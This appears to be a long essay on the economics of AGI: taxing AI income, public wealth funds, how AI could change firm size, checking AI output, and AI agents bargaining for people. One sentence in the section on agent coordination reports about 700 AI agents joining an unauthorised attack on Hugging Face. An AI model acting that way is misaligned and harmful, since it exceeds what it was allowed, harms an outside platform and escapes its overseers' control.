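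Alaska became an American state in 1959, nine years before the discovery of its largest oil field. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the oil income into a fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Norway's fund pays for public services, whereas Alaska's gives people money. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, much as rentier theory would predict, and elections continued as before. In 2016, however, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Politicians can therefore cut the dividend, but Alaskans can vote them out. Alaska is also part of a much larger country with its own courts, army and taxes, which makes it a poor model for a whole nation living on income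 from AI.

The order in which oil money and democratic control arrive seems to matter most for whether people can correct the government's decisions about the money. Omanis gained schools and clinics, as Norwegians did, but a sultan decided how much to spend on them. Norwegians and Alaskans already controlled their governments when the oil money came. The order doesn't determine everything, since Venezuela was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and its democracy lasted four decades before elected leaders dismantled it.

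### People whom states support without needing their work

One objection to the general argument about disempowerment was that pensioners vote and receive support even though the state no longer needs their labour. Trammell and Ho extend the point to disabled and destitute people. They say that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to such groups, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing forever.

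Trammell and Ho also explain how support for people could continue even if the recipients had no leverage. If a small group owned all the robots and paid taxes to support everyone else, an owner who cheated on her taxes would face a legal system funded by the other owners' taxes. Each owner would pay because the others would punish anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho concede that this arrangement is fragile, since a shock or a new deal among the owners could end it.

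Today's beneficiaries are also a minority, whereas after AGI nearly everyone could need support. Support would then be far more expensive, but its recipients would be an overwhelming majority of voters, which would give them a lot of formal power. Their ability to use that power would depend on whether a government could still collect money from the companies that had it. AI differs a good deal from oil in this respect.

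### Where AI money would come from, and who could reach it

Because an oil field cannot be moved, a government controls access to it and can count the barrels that leave the port. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and notes that the high initial investment it needs tends to favour state ownership. By contrast, a company can sell AI services in a country where it has no office, data centre or staff. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers an extreme scenario in which a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, absorb much of the world economy. Such companies could threaten to withdraw their services from a whole country, which he calls the equivalent of a national strike. A government facing that threat would be in a much weaker position than the ruler of an oil state.

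Most countries might therefore need their people less, as an oil state does, but have less money rather than more. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* points out that most OECD countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, and that they can lose the right to tax profits if the profits go to companies abroad. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and pays 30 percent of it, or $18,000, in tax. Her employer replaces her with an AI service that costs $50,000 a year. The employer's profit rises by $10,000, and a 20 percent tax brings in $2,000 of that. If the AI company is foreign and pays no tax in the country, the government loses $16,000 a year and may also have to pay the worker unemployment benefit.

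Even the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, depends heavily on taxing work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, puts labour's share of federal revenue at 84 percent. It also shows why AI may not produce oil-sized rents. A monopoly would make large profits that the government could tax, but if many companies offered similar systems, competition would push prices towards cost and most of the gain would go to customers. Falling prices would help anyone who still had an income, but the paper warns that they would make the federal debt harder to repay. An AI company must also keep paying for new models to stay ahead of its competitors, whereas an oil field keeps much of its value when someone else finds another.

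Other differences make AI more worrying than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and Drago and Laine note that AI would give them no such deadline. An oil state also needs officials and soldiers, whereas AI and robots might eventually do both jobs. Oil states are a fair guide to how governments behave when they need their people's taxes less, but they offer little evidence about governments that don't need officials or soldiers either.

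Korinek and Lockwood (2026) look at what governments could tax instead. In their first stage, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming, so governments could tax what people buy. In the second stage, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and consume a growing share of resources, which leaves too little human consumption to tax. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. If AI capital would grow by 10 percent a year untaxed, for example, taking 4 percent a year slows its growth to about 6 percent, so people get more now and less later. The best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. This assumes that someone can still collect the tax.

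### Could tax and welfare systems adapt in time?

Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND had groups of players respond to imaginary crises caused by AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 of these games, which covered an economic crisis and a scenario for business and civil society. Each usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had worked in government, heads of companies and civil-society groups, AI policy researchers and think-tank staff. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard form, an AI tool at RAND combined the notes, and staff checked the result.

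In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs too quickly for retraining or unemployment insurance to keep up. They saw income tax revenue shrinking just as demand for public spending rose. They worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. They found no good answer to competition with China, because slowing down and speeding up both looked dangerous. RAND recommends that legislators approve emergency spending in advance, to start automatically when job losses pass a threshold. It also recommends testing basic income and shorter working weeks before a crisis, and coordinating AI taxes between countries so that companies can't avoid them by moving.

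The games are useful for finding gaps in existing plans, but they can't show how likely a fiscal crisis is, because the designers put the crisis into the scenario. Two hours of discussion also can't reproduce a real budget negotiation, with lobbyists, voters and a divided legislature. Agreement across 26 games is weaker evidence if the players had read the same warnings beforehand. The result that probably deserves the most attention is that a government with good policies available can still fail to adapt because it starts too late.

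*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by two Google DeepMind economists for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies on how they affect people's agency and democratic power, how they affect welfare and resilience, how well they would last across different economic futures, and how feasible they are. Judging agency separately from welfare is sensible, because a generous benefit can leave its recipients as dependent as Omanis are on their ruler. The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that don't represent Google's official view, but Jacobs and Imas work for a company that would pay many of the taxes under discussion.

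*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures for conditions ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labour. It uses multiple AI agents to evaluate the measures automatically, and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with some targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people below a certain income receive money instead of paying tax. With a threshold of $30,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone who earns $10,000 gets half of the $20,000 shortfall, and someone who earns nothing gets $15,000. Payments rise automatically as wages fall, so the legislature wouldn't have to pass a new law during a crisis, but total spending also grows as revenue from taxes on wages disappears. The AI evaluation can compare designs, but it doesn't show that a legislature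 would pass one, or keep it once its recipients had little economic power. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who work through long-term scenarios for the US economy and federal debt, also favour policies that hold up across very different outcomes.

Owning part of the AI companies would avoid some of the problems with taxing them. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. A basic income gives people the least, because they can only vote for politicians who tax the companies. A state wealth fund can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Citizens who own shares themselves can do the same without going through the state. At the other extreme, they imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some piece of equipment, as a substitute for going on strike. They admit that this might sound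 cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous.

The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens, though OpenAI didn't specify where the money would come from. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its shares to a "public benefit fund" for problems that AI causes. That stake could become very valuable, but it couldn't outvote the other owners on its own.

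## Companies coordinated by AI

Whether owning shares would give people any influence depends partly on the kind of companies AI produces. Shareholders in one enormous firm would have very different ways to change its conduct than shareholders in thousands of tiny firms. Coase argued that a firm grows until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, which gives a way to compare predictions about company size.

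Suppose managing the nth unit inside a firm costs c × n, where a unit is any job the firm could do itself or buy, such as the plumbing in a house. The cost rises with n because each new unit has to fit with all the others. Buying the job from outside costs t in searching, bargaining and checking. The firm adds units while c × n is less than t, so it stops at n = t/c. If t is 100 and c is 1, it has 100 units.

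If AI cuts t to 10 and c stays the same, the firm shrinks to 10 units and buys the rest. If AI cuts c to 0.1 and t stays the same, the firm grows to 1,000 units. If AI cuts both tenfold, the firm stays at 100 units but coordinating them costs a tenth as much, a change that firm size alone wouldn't reveal. Firms become unnecessary only if t falls below c, because then even a single unit is cheaper to buy than to manage.

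### Which cost falls faster

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect the cost of buying from outside to fall faster. A company that combines software from many suppliers has often had to make each supplier's system work with all the others. Twenty suppliers form 190 pairs and forty form 780, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of suppliers. If each supplier instead connects to a shared protocol, a common format for requests and results, forty suppliers need only forty connections. Companies have tried this before, but the connections broke whenever a supplier changed its system. AI agents could cope better because they can interpret a vague request and translate one company's records into another's format.

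Klein and Wieczorek describe a company shaped like an hourglass. At the top, a customer tells an AI interface what she wants. A thin middle layer of protocols and rules turns her request into tasks, and specialised agents at the bottom compete to carry them out. Somebody still has to set the rules in the middle layer. Klein and Wieczorek also argue that knowledge in fields such as medicine and law goes out of date ever faster, which favours specialists who can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients.

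When several suppliers contribute to a task, someone must check that their contributions fit together. The hourglass works only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. If it grew with the square root, for example, a task with 16 suppliers would cost four times as much to check as a task with one. If every combination needed its own tests, or nobody could tell which of the 16 had caused a failure, the advantage would disappear. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, so they have an interest in the prediction, but it is precise enough for others to test. They predict that adding a supplier will cost about the same however many there already are, and that the cost of coordination per task will stay stable as the network grows.

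Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour central control and larger firms. They restate Hayek's argument about local knowledge as an argument about ownership, using the example of a café chain. A local manager knows what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. If she owns the café and its ovens, she has a good reason to learn more, because she could profit from the knowledge even if she fell out with the chain. She loses that reason if the chain owns the ovens, and the chain gains nothing in return, since in the paper's model the ovens are useless without her knowledge. She should therefore own the café as long as the knowledge stays in her head.

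AI can turn what she knows into data. Headquarters can learn from sales records what sells on a wet Tuesday, and can then own the knowledge as well as the ovens and plan for all the cafés together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs all the cafés' assets together, and α is the share of her contribution that she could make without headquarters. Under the rule for dividing the proceeds, central ownership adds (λ − 1)/6 to her incentive to invest and subtracts α/2. Comparing the two gives the condition. If she could make a fifth of her contribution alone, joint direction would have to make her effort more than 60 percent more productive. If she could make none of it alone, any increase in productivity would be enough.

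AI also lets headquarters analyse more information than any human manager could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, but the studies of industrial concentration they use mostly concern earlier information technology.

The main disagreement is over whether AI weakens Hayek's argument for decentralisation. Klein and Wieczorek think that decentralised systems will still adapt to local conditions faster than centralised ones, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI removes much of that advantage. Both could be right about different industries. Headquarters can see a café's sales within seconds, but for years only a few specialists may know how to perform a new surgical technique. Klein and Wieczorek do expect consolidation where knowledge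 is stable or a business needs a lot of capital.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how agents that carry out long tasks with little oversight might reshape organisations, and which institutions markets would then need. Their survey for economists, *An Economy of AI Agents*, leaves both questions open. Koh has since proposed part of an answer with two colleagues at Google DeepMind, Alex Imas and Shane Legg.

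### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates two abilities that discussions of AI progress usually combine. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination is the ability to work productively with others, for example by passing on information without losing any of it. In the paper's model, competence determines how much a firm of a given size produces per worker, and coordination determines how that amount changes as the firm grows. Imas, Koh and Legg also wrote an essay on the model, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), for the DeepMind Institute's series on the economics of intelligence.

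In their worked example, output per worker in a firm with m members is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

L is the firm's competence and y is its members' average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The third is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work, and the last is the attention that dealing with colleagues costs. If y is below 1, the lost attention eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker peaks at a size of

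m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula, so if AI becomes twice as competent, a firm of AI agents produces twice as much but has the same best size. The best size does rise with coordination, from 6 when y is 0.75 to about 34 when y is 0.95 and 174 when y is 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. In the earlier example, the cost of managing another unit would stop rising, and only demand for its products would limit the firm. Imas and colleagues call AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human at every task and "supercooperative" if its coordination is above this threshold. They admit that the formula is a little ad hoc, but the threshold also appears in their more general model.

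They then follow an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. The measure of competence is lowered sharply by weaknesses, so each of them scores only 1.8 alone, but a firm with as many coders as writers scores 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of a single AI model lack it because they share the same weaknesses. The last two people are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but whose coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. Copies of the AI cost 1 each to run. The firms sell to a large market, which takes any quantity at a fixed price, and later also to a small one that is soon saturated.

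| Stage of AI | Firms | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Two firms of seven people | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person in competence and coordination | AI-only firms of about seven copies compete with human firms | Keep their jobs, earn 2.90 | Keep their jobs, earn 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | AI-only firms still work best with about seven copies | Move to the small market, earn 0.39 | Work with AI, earn 0.48 |
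| Supercooperative AI | One giant AI firm supplies the large market | Keep their jobs in the small market | Some lose their jobs |
| Both | One giant AI firm supplies the large market | Keep their jobs in the small market | Lose their jobs |

In the second row, wages fall by 30 percent for the specialists and 46 percent for the coordinators, but nobody loses a job. Cheap copies of the AI increase output and lower the price of that output, so human skills are no longer scarce. Imas (aleximas on Substack) expects AI's impact to show up in wages before employment or market structure. If he is right, steady employment is poor evidence that AI has had little effect.

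Imas and colleagues find that job losses can be gradual or sudden when they raise the income people could get outside these firms from 0.25 to 1. If the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills slowly improve, a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists a few at a time. If its task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when coordination is near 0.85, because AI-only firms have become cheaper than human ones. That is well below the coordination threshold of 1 for a giant firm, so sudden job losses could come long before one appears.

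There is some evidence for mosaic intelligence among people. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), the DeepMind team tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. But people's advantage over AI may not last, because a real company could combine AI systems with different weaknesses from several developers. The model contains only one kind of AI.

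The model is also more informative about costs than about power. It assumes that every firm breaks even, because a rival could offer to replace it on better terms. In reality, a rival to a giant AI firm would have to start almost as large, and until one did, the giant could raise prices and keep the profit. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice. Even in the model, the giant eventually needs fewer agents as their coordination improves, because fewer can produce everything customers will buy.

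### A shop run by Claude, and larger teams of agents

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a real business. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The business's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers.

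Anthropic described the second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer Claude models, given the shopkeeper better records of its costs, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. Another Claude agent acted as chief executive and cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent, but it still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote, had helped more than the AI chief executive. That fits the idea that a manager built on the same model as the worker tends to share the worker's weaknesses. Imas and colleagues conclude from Project Vend and a related benchmark that AI-run shops get worse over long periods unless people build substantial support around them.

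A shop with a few agents is weak evidence about large organisations, but tests of agent teams also show poor coordination. Imas and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose multi-agent systems failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or failed to check it properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. In groups without coordination, early errors became up to 17.2 times larger.

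Toby Ord's 2026 estimates are the most direct evidence on the threshold. He found that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents produce about three to five times as much as one. That power corresponds to y in the formula, which must exceed 1 for a giant firm to emerge. Imas and colleagues note that Ord's measure probably understates the value of AI teams because it ignores how much faster a team can finish. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. In his experience, agents that train together easily settle into working separately.

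The threshold may still be within reach. The failure rates come from systems tested in 2025, and individual models have improved a great deal since. Coordination also depends on the rules agents work under. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents that bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. If such rules work well, a company could improve its agents' coordination without waiting for a better model. Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

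Human companies have begun to change too. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar firms of the same age, with proportionally fewer managers and entry-level workers. AI may not explain the whole gap, since these start-ups may differ from others in other ways. Headcount also leaves out AI agents. A company with 30 employees and 500 agents may coordinate more work internally than one with 200 employees, so Imas and colleagues recommend counting both employees and agents. Until someone does, the evidence shows only that AI lets some firms manage with fewer people, not whether firms are getting smaller in Coase's sense.

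### The people who check the work

Many of the people who stay in these companies may spend their time checking what AI has done. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether something worked. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "Measurability Gap".

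Suppose a company's AI agents draft 1,000 contracts a day for $1 each, and its ten lawyers can each check eight a day for $60 per contract. The lawyers check 80 contracts, or 8 percent of the total. If the agents' output doubles and the lawyers keep working at the same rate, that share falls to 4 percent.

The company may still find it profitable to send out the other contracts unchecked. Say it earns $20 on each one, and one in a hundred contains a mistake that costs somebody $5,000. The average harm is $50 per contract, so the company would lose $30 on each if it had to pay for all of it. If customers and other people bear four-fifths of the harm, the company pays $10 and makes $10. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They fear a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises rapidly while less and less of it is what people wanted.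 They recommend liability rules that would make companies bear these costs. In this example, such rules would be enough to make sending unchecked contracts unprofitable.

There may also be fewer people who can check the AI's work. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract partly by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones as juniors. If AI does the drafting, companies have less reason to hire juniors, and fewer people become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

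The damage would take a long time to show. Suppose a profession has 100 experts, four retire each year, and training takes ten years. If companies stop hiring juniors, those already in training will replace the retirees for a decade. If companies start hiring again as soon as a retiree can't be replaced, the new recruits will take ten years to train, and by then only 60 experts will be left. Catalini and colleagues hope that AI could speed up training by giving people simulated cases to practise on. If that cut training to three years, the profession would lose 12 experts instead of 40.

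So far there is evidence only for the first step. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which employment of junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 percent because companies hired fewer of them, while senior employment and pay held steady or rose. Nobody has yet shown that a shortage of experts followed.

Catalini is a cofounder of the payments company Lightspark and founded MIT's Crypto Economics Lab. He discussed the paper in *AI just gave you superpowers*, published in the newsletter of the venture-capital firm a16z crypto. This background is a reason for caution about the paper's advice to invest in cryptographic records of where information comes from. The paper's argument about the cost of checking doesn't depend on that advice.

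A more serious objection to the argument is that a company doesn't need to check everything. If the ten lawyers choose their 80 contracts a day at random, they will have checked 1,600 after 20 working days. If 5 percent of contracts are faulty, they will find about 80 bad ones and know that something is wrong. But random checks are poor at finding rare, disastrous mistakes. If one contract in 10,000 would ruin a customer, the lawyers have about an 85 percent chance of seeing none of them in those 20 days. They also can't detect mistakes that only become visible years later. Using another AI to check the rest would help less than it seems if both systems miss the same errors.

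### Whether the checkers can correct the company

People who find bad contracts can't necessarily correct the company that produces them. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to become a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and other people verify it and take responsibility. Suppose one of the lawyers finds that the contracts contain no errors but trap customers in terms they don't understand. She can report it, but unless she can stop the contracts from going out, the people who set the company's goals can ignore her. If competitors use the same terms, they may have good commercial reasons to ignore her. If she objects often, the company could also replace her with a lawyer who rarely does.

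Her bargaining power depends on how much the company needs her. In the model by Imas and colleagues, coordinators are in the strongest position once AI becomes supercompetent, because AI firms still need them to make the agents work together. But they are the first to lose their jobs when AI coordinates well enough to do without them. A giant firm can take over the large market at that same threshold, so people would lose their influence inside the company just as it became most important.

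Correction would then have to come from owners, customers, courts and regulators. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can turn into concentrated political power, which would make a giant firm harder to regulate. In an hourglass network, where suppliers connect through shared protocols in the middle, customers could leave a small supplier much more easily than they could leave a giant firm. But people checking one supplier's work wouldn't see the whole product. Klein and Wieczorek also acknowledge that the protocols could become proprietary gatekeepers. If they did, regulators would need the power to change the protocols as well as punish individual suppliers.

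Tests suggest that teams of AI agents still coordinate poorly, so for now most companies need human coordinators, who can still correct many mistakes. These coordinators would keep more of that ability if companies gave checkers the authority to halt a product and kept training juniors whose work AI could already do. Both measures cost money, so a company that adopts them may lose business to competitors that don't. Liability rules would reduce that disadvantage by making those competitors pay for mistakes they failed to catch.

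## Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

Liability rules make a company pay for harming outsiders after the harm is done, if someone can prove it in court. Séb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that people could agree on a price for the harm beforehand. Everyone would have an AI delegate that knows what bothers them and what they would accept in exchange for putting up with it. The delegates would then reach private agreements on many matters that governments now regulate, such as noise, traffic and building. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

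### What a deal about noise is worth

Krier starts from Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without regulation if bargaining took little time and money. Suppose a factory's night shift disturbs 1,000 households and harms each of them by $30. Insulating the machines would cost $20,000 and prevent all $30,000 of harm. If the law lets the factory make noise, each household could offer it $25 to insulate the machines. The factory would collect $25,000, spend $20,000 and keep $5,000, and each household would be $5 better off.

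Somebody has to contact the 1,000 households, explain the offer, collect the money and deal with those who don't answer. If this takes $25 in time and fees per household, bargaining costs $25,000, which is more than the $10,000 gain from the deal, so nobody tries. If AI delegates can do it for $0.10 per household, bargaining costs $100 and $9,900 of the gain remains.

A regulator could produce the same gain without any bargaining by ordering the factory to insulate its machines, but Krier, following Hayek, objects that the regulator doesn't know the figures. If the noise did only $10 of harm to each household, the order would force the factory to spend $20,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. Households that had to pay for the insulation themselves would put up with the noise instead.

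Krier applies the idea to much smaller decisions. A delivery truck's agent would see a higher price for entering a street where a child with asthma lives, and compare the fee with the cost of a detour. If a woman in labour needed to get to hospital quickly, her neighbours' agents would drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the road. Taxis could pay to cut through a London neighbourhood that now bans cars at certain times.

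For community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that delegates give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth. Yet when he discusses an ugly building in a residential area, he lets the developer buy the residents' consent. Somebody would have to decide which disputes go to a vote and which go to the market. Delegates can't settle that by bargaining, because bargaining would already be using one of the two methods.

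### Households that hide their harm

The $9,900 gain depends on households telling the truth. Suppose the noise costs half of them $50 and the other half $10, and only each household knows its own cost. The average is still $30, so insulation is still worthwhile. But if people pay according to the harm they report, a household that loses $50 can save up to $40 by reporting $10. If every such household does this, all the households together offer only $10,000 and the noise continues.

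The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even two people can't fully escape this problem. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for the item, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal would benefit both. No set of bargaining rules can then produce a deal every time one is worthwhile, provided that both sides take part voluntarily, each pursues its own interest and no outsider adds money. The loss can be fairly small. If each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible rules produce a deal only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. These rules still capture about 84 percent of the possible gains, because the deals that fail are the least valuable.

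George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that large groups can do far worse. In a group of 1,000, one household's report almost never changes whether the factory insulates its machines, so the household has little to lose by understating how much the noise harms it. If every household can refuse to pay more than quiet is worth to it, no scheme can reliably collect much more than $10 from each, which would cover half the cost of the insulation. As such a group grows, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero.

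Faster computers don't solve this, because both theorems already assume that bargaining costs nothing. A loyal delegate might even understate the harm better than its owner would. A government avoids the problem by making payment compulsory. It can tax every household $20 to pay for the insulation, which leaves half of them $30 better off and the other half $10 worse off.

AI could also help by making the harm less private. Suppose delegates could share sleep records that nobody can fake. A household that sleeps through the noise would share its records to prove that it should pay only $10. Households that withheld their records would then reveal that they lose $50. This would get around the theorem by changing its assumptions, but people would have to disclose how they sleep or pay the higher price. It also wouldn't work for harms that leave no record, such as disliking the look of a building.

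### Krier's answer to holdouts

Krier doesn't mention either theorem, but he considers the resident who demands an absurd price. He proposes that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Every homeowner receives the same payment. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true figure, since an inflated one might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase the payment.

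Suppose a developer needs the consent of all 100 homeowners in a club and must pay each of them the same price. If 99 would accept $1,000 and one would accept $5,000, the developer must pay everyone $5,000, or $500,000 in total. The last homeowner has a reason to exaggerate, because if she claims to need $6,000 and the developer still agrees, she gets $6,000. The club could remove this temptation by letting the developer name a price that each homeowner can only accept or refuse. But she would then refuse a developer who could afford only $2,000 each, even though the $200,000 total would be almost twice the $104,000 that the homeowners need.

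Krier adds two penalties for holding out. One is a tax on the price people claim, in the style of the economist Arnold Harberger. At 1 percent, someone who tried to block a development by claiming that her house was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The other makes any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Their delegates would work out the loss and demand the money.

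Both penalties could discourage bluffing, but they also charge the widow who truly wouldn't leave her home for any ordinary sum. They work by dropping the condition that nobody loses by taking part, as a government does when it taxes people for insulation they don't want. That may be sensible, but somebody then has to set the tax rate and decide whose losses count, and homeowners would lobby over those decisions as they now lobby over planning permission.

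### Money, rights and the state

If the households had a legal right to quiet, the factory would have to pay them $30,000 to keep making noise or spend $20,000 on insulation. It would insulate, and the households would pay nothing. In this simple example, the factory gets insulated whoever holds the right, but the right determines who pays the $20,000.

The initial assignment of rights can also determine whether the noise stops. Suppose each of 1,000 households would demand $30 to accept the noise but can afford only $5 to prevent it. Without a right to quiet, they can raise only $5,000, and the noise continues. With the right, they get silence. Krier acknowledges this problem with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. He calls the initial assignment a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights that courts have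 developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them.

To help poorer people bargain, Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic delegates, much as they provide public defenders, or give everyone vouchers or computing credits. A free delegate would negotiate better for the household with $5, but it couldn't offer money that the household doesn't have. Krier's idea about coalitions is more promising. He imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents agreeing within moments on a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions. Poor neighbourhoods often fail to resist polluters because organising takes time and money, and delegates could reduce both. The residents would still need a right to refuse the emissions, or the factory could ignore their price.

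They would also need a court to make the factory pay. Krier accepts that the state, which he says would become a "framework guarantor", must define and enforce rights. He also accepts that it must forbid some acts outright, such as releasing a pathogen, because nobody can put a sensible price on them. He admits that no outside court can hold the state to its promises, a problem he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He answers that public prices and automated audits would make theft and bribery easier to see. But a government that doesn't need its people's work or taxes might not mind if they saw its corruption, so private bargaining wouldn't remove the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

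Readers who sent comments to the essay's publisher, the Cosmos Institute, raised other doubts. One asked what would stop someone with a more powerful agent from cheating the payment system. Another argued that suppliers often have better uses for their computing power than bargaining with consumers, even if they might lose a coalition of customers to a competitor. A third thought that much of the world Krier describes was already possible and that people hate it. If so, cheaper bargaining won't remove one obstacle to pricing every nuisance, which is that people don't want a bill for each one.

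### Telling a delegate what you want

An AI agent needs accurate information about what a person wants before it can bargain for them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes two ways this can go wrong. People can't put all their wishes into words, and agents can misread or invent what people have told them. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbours and many other things. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each preference right, independently of the others, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting two right but only a 54 percent chance of getting all twelve right when there are twelve. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner for choices that involve few preferences.

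The delegate also has to choose when to consult its owner, because checking before every small deal would use up the time it was supposed to save. If the owner's time is worth $25 an hour, six minutes of it costs $2.50, which is 25 times the $0.10 cost that made bargaining over the factory cheap.

Agents might also help people discover what they want. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that notices a buyer repeatedly choosing houses with large windows near parks, and asks whether green space and daylight matter to her. But an agent that suggests preferences can also create them. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to produce, which would make people's choices weaker evidence of what is good for them. If delegates gradually persuaded the 1,000 households not to mind the factory, the price of making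 noise would fall, and this would count as an improvement in Krier's market whether or not anyone slept better.

### A simulated market

Agents' competence at trading is easier to test. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 invented customers looked for a meal or a building contractor among 300 invented businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

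Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of getting everything she asked for, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price. If the flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives the customer a net gain of $12, but one at the same price without the live music she asked for leaves her with a loss of $10.

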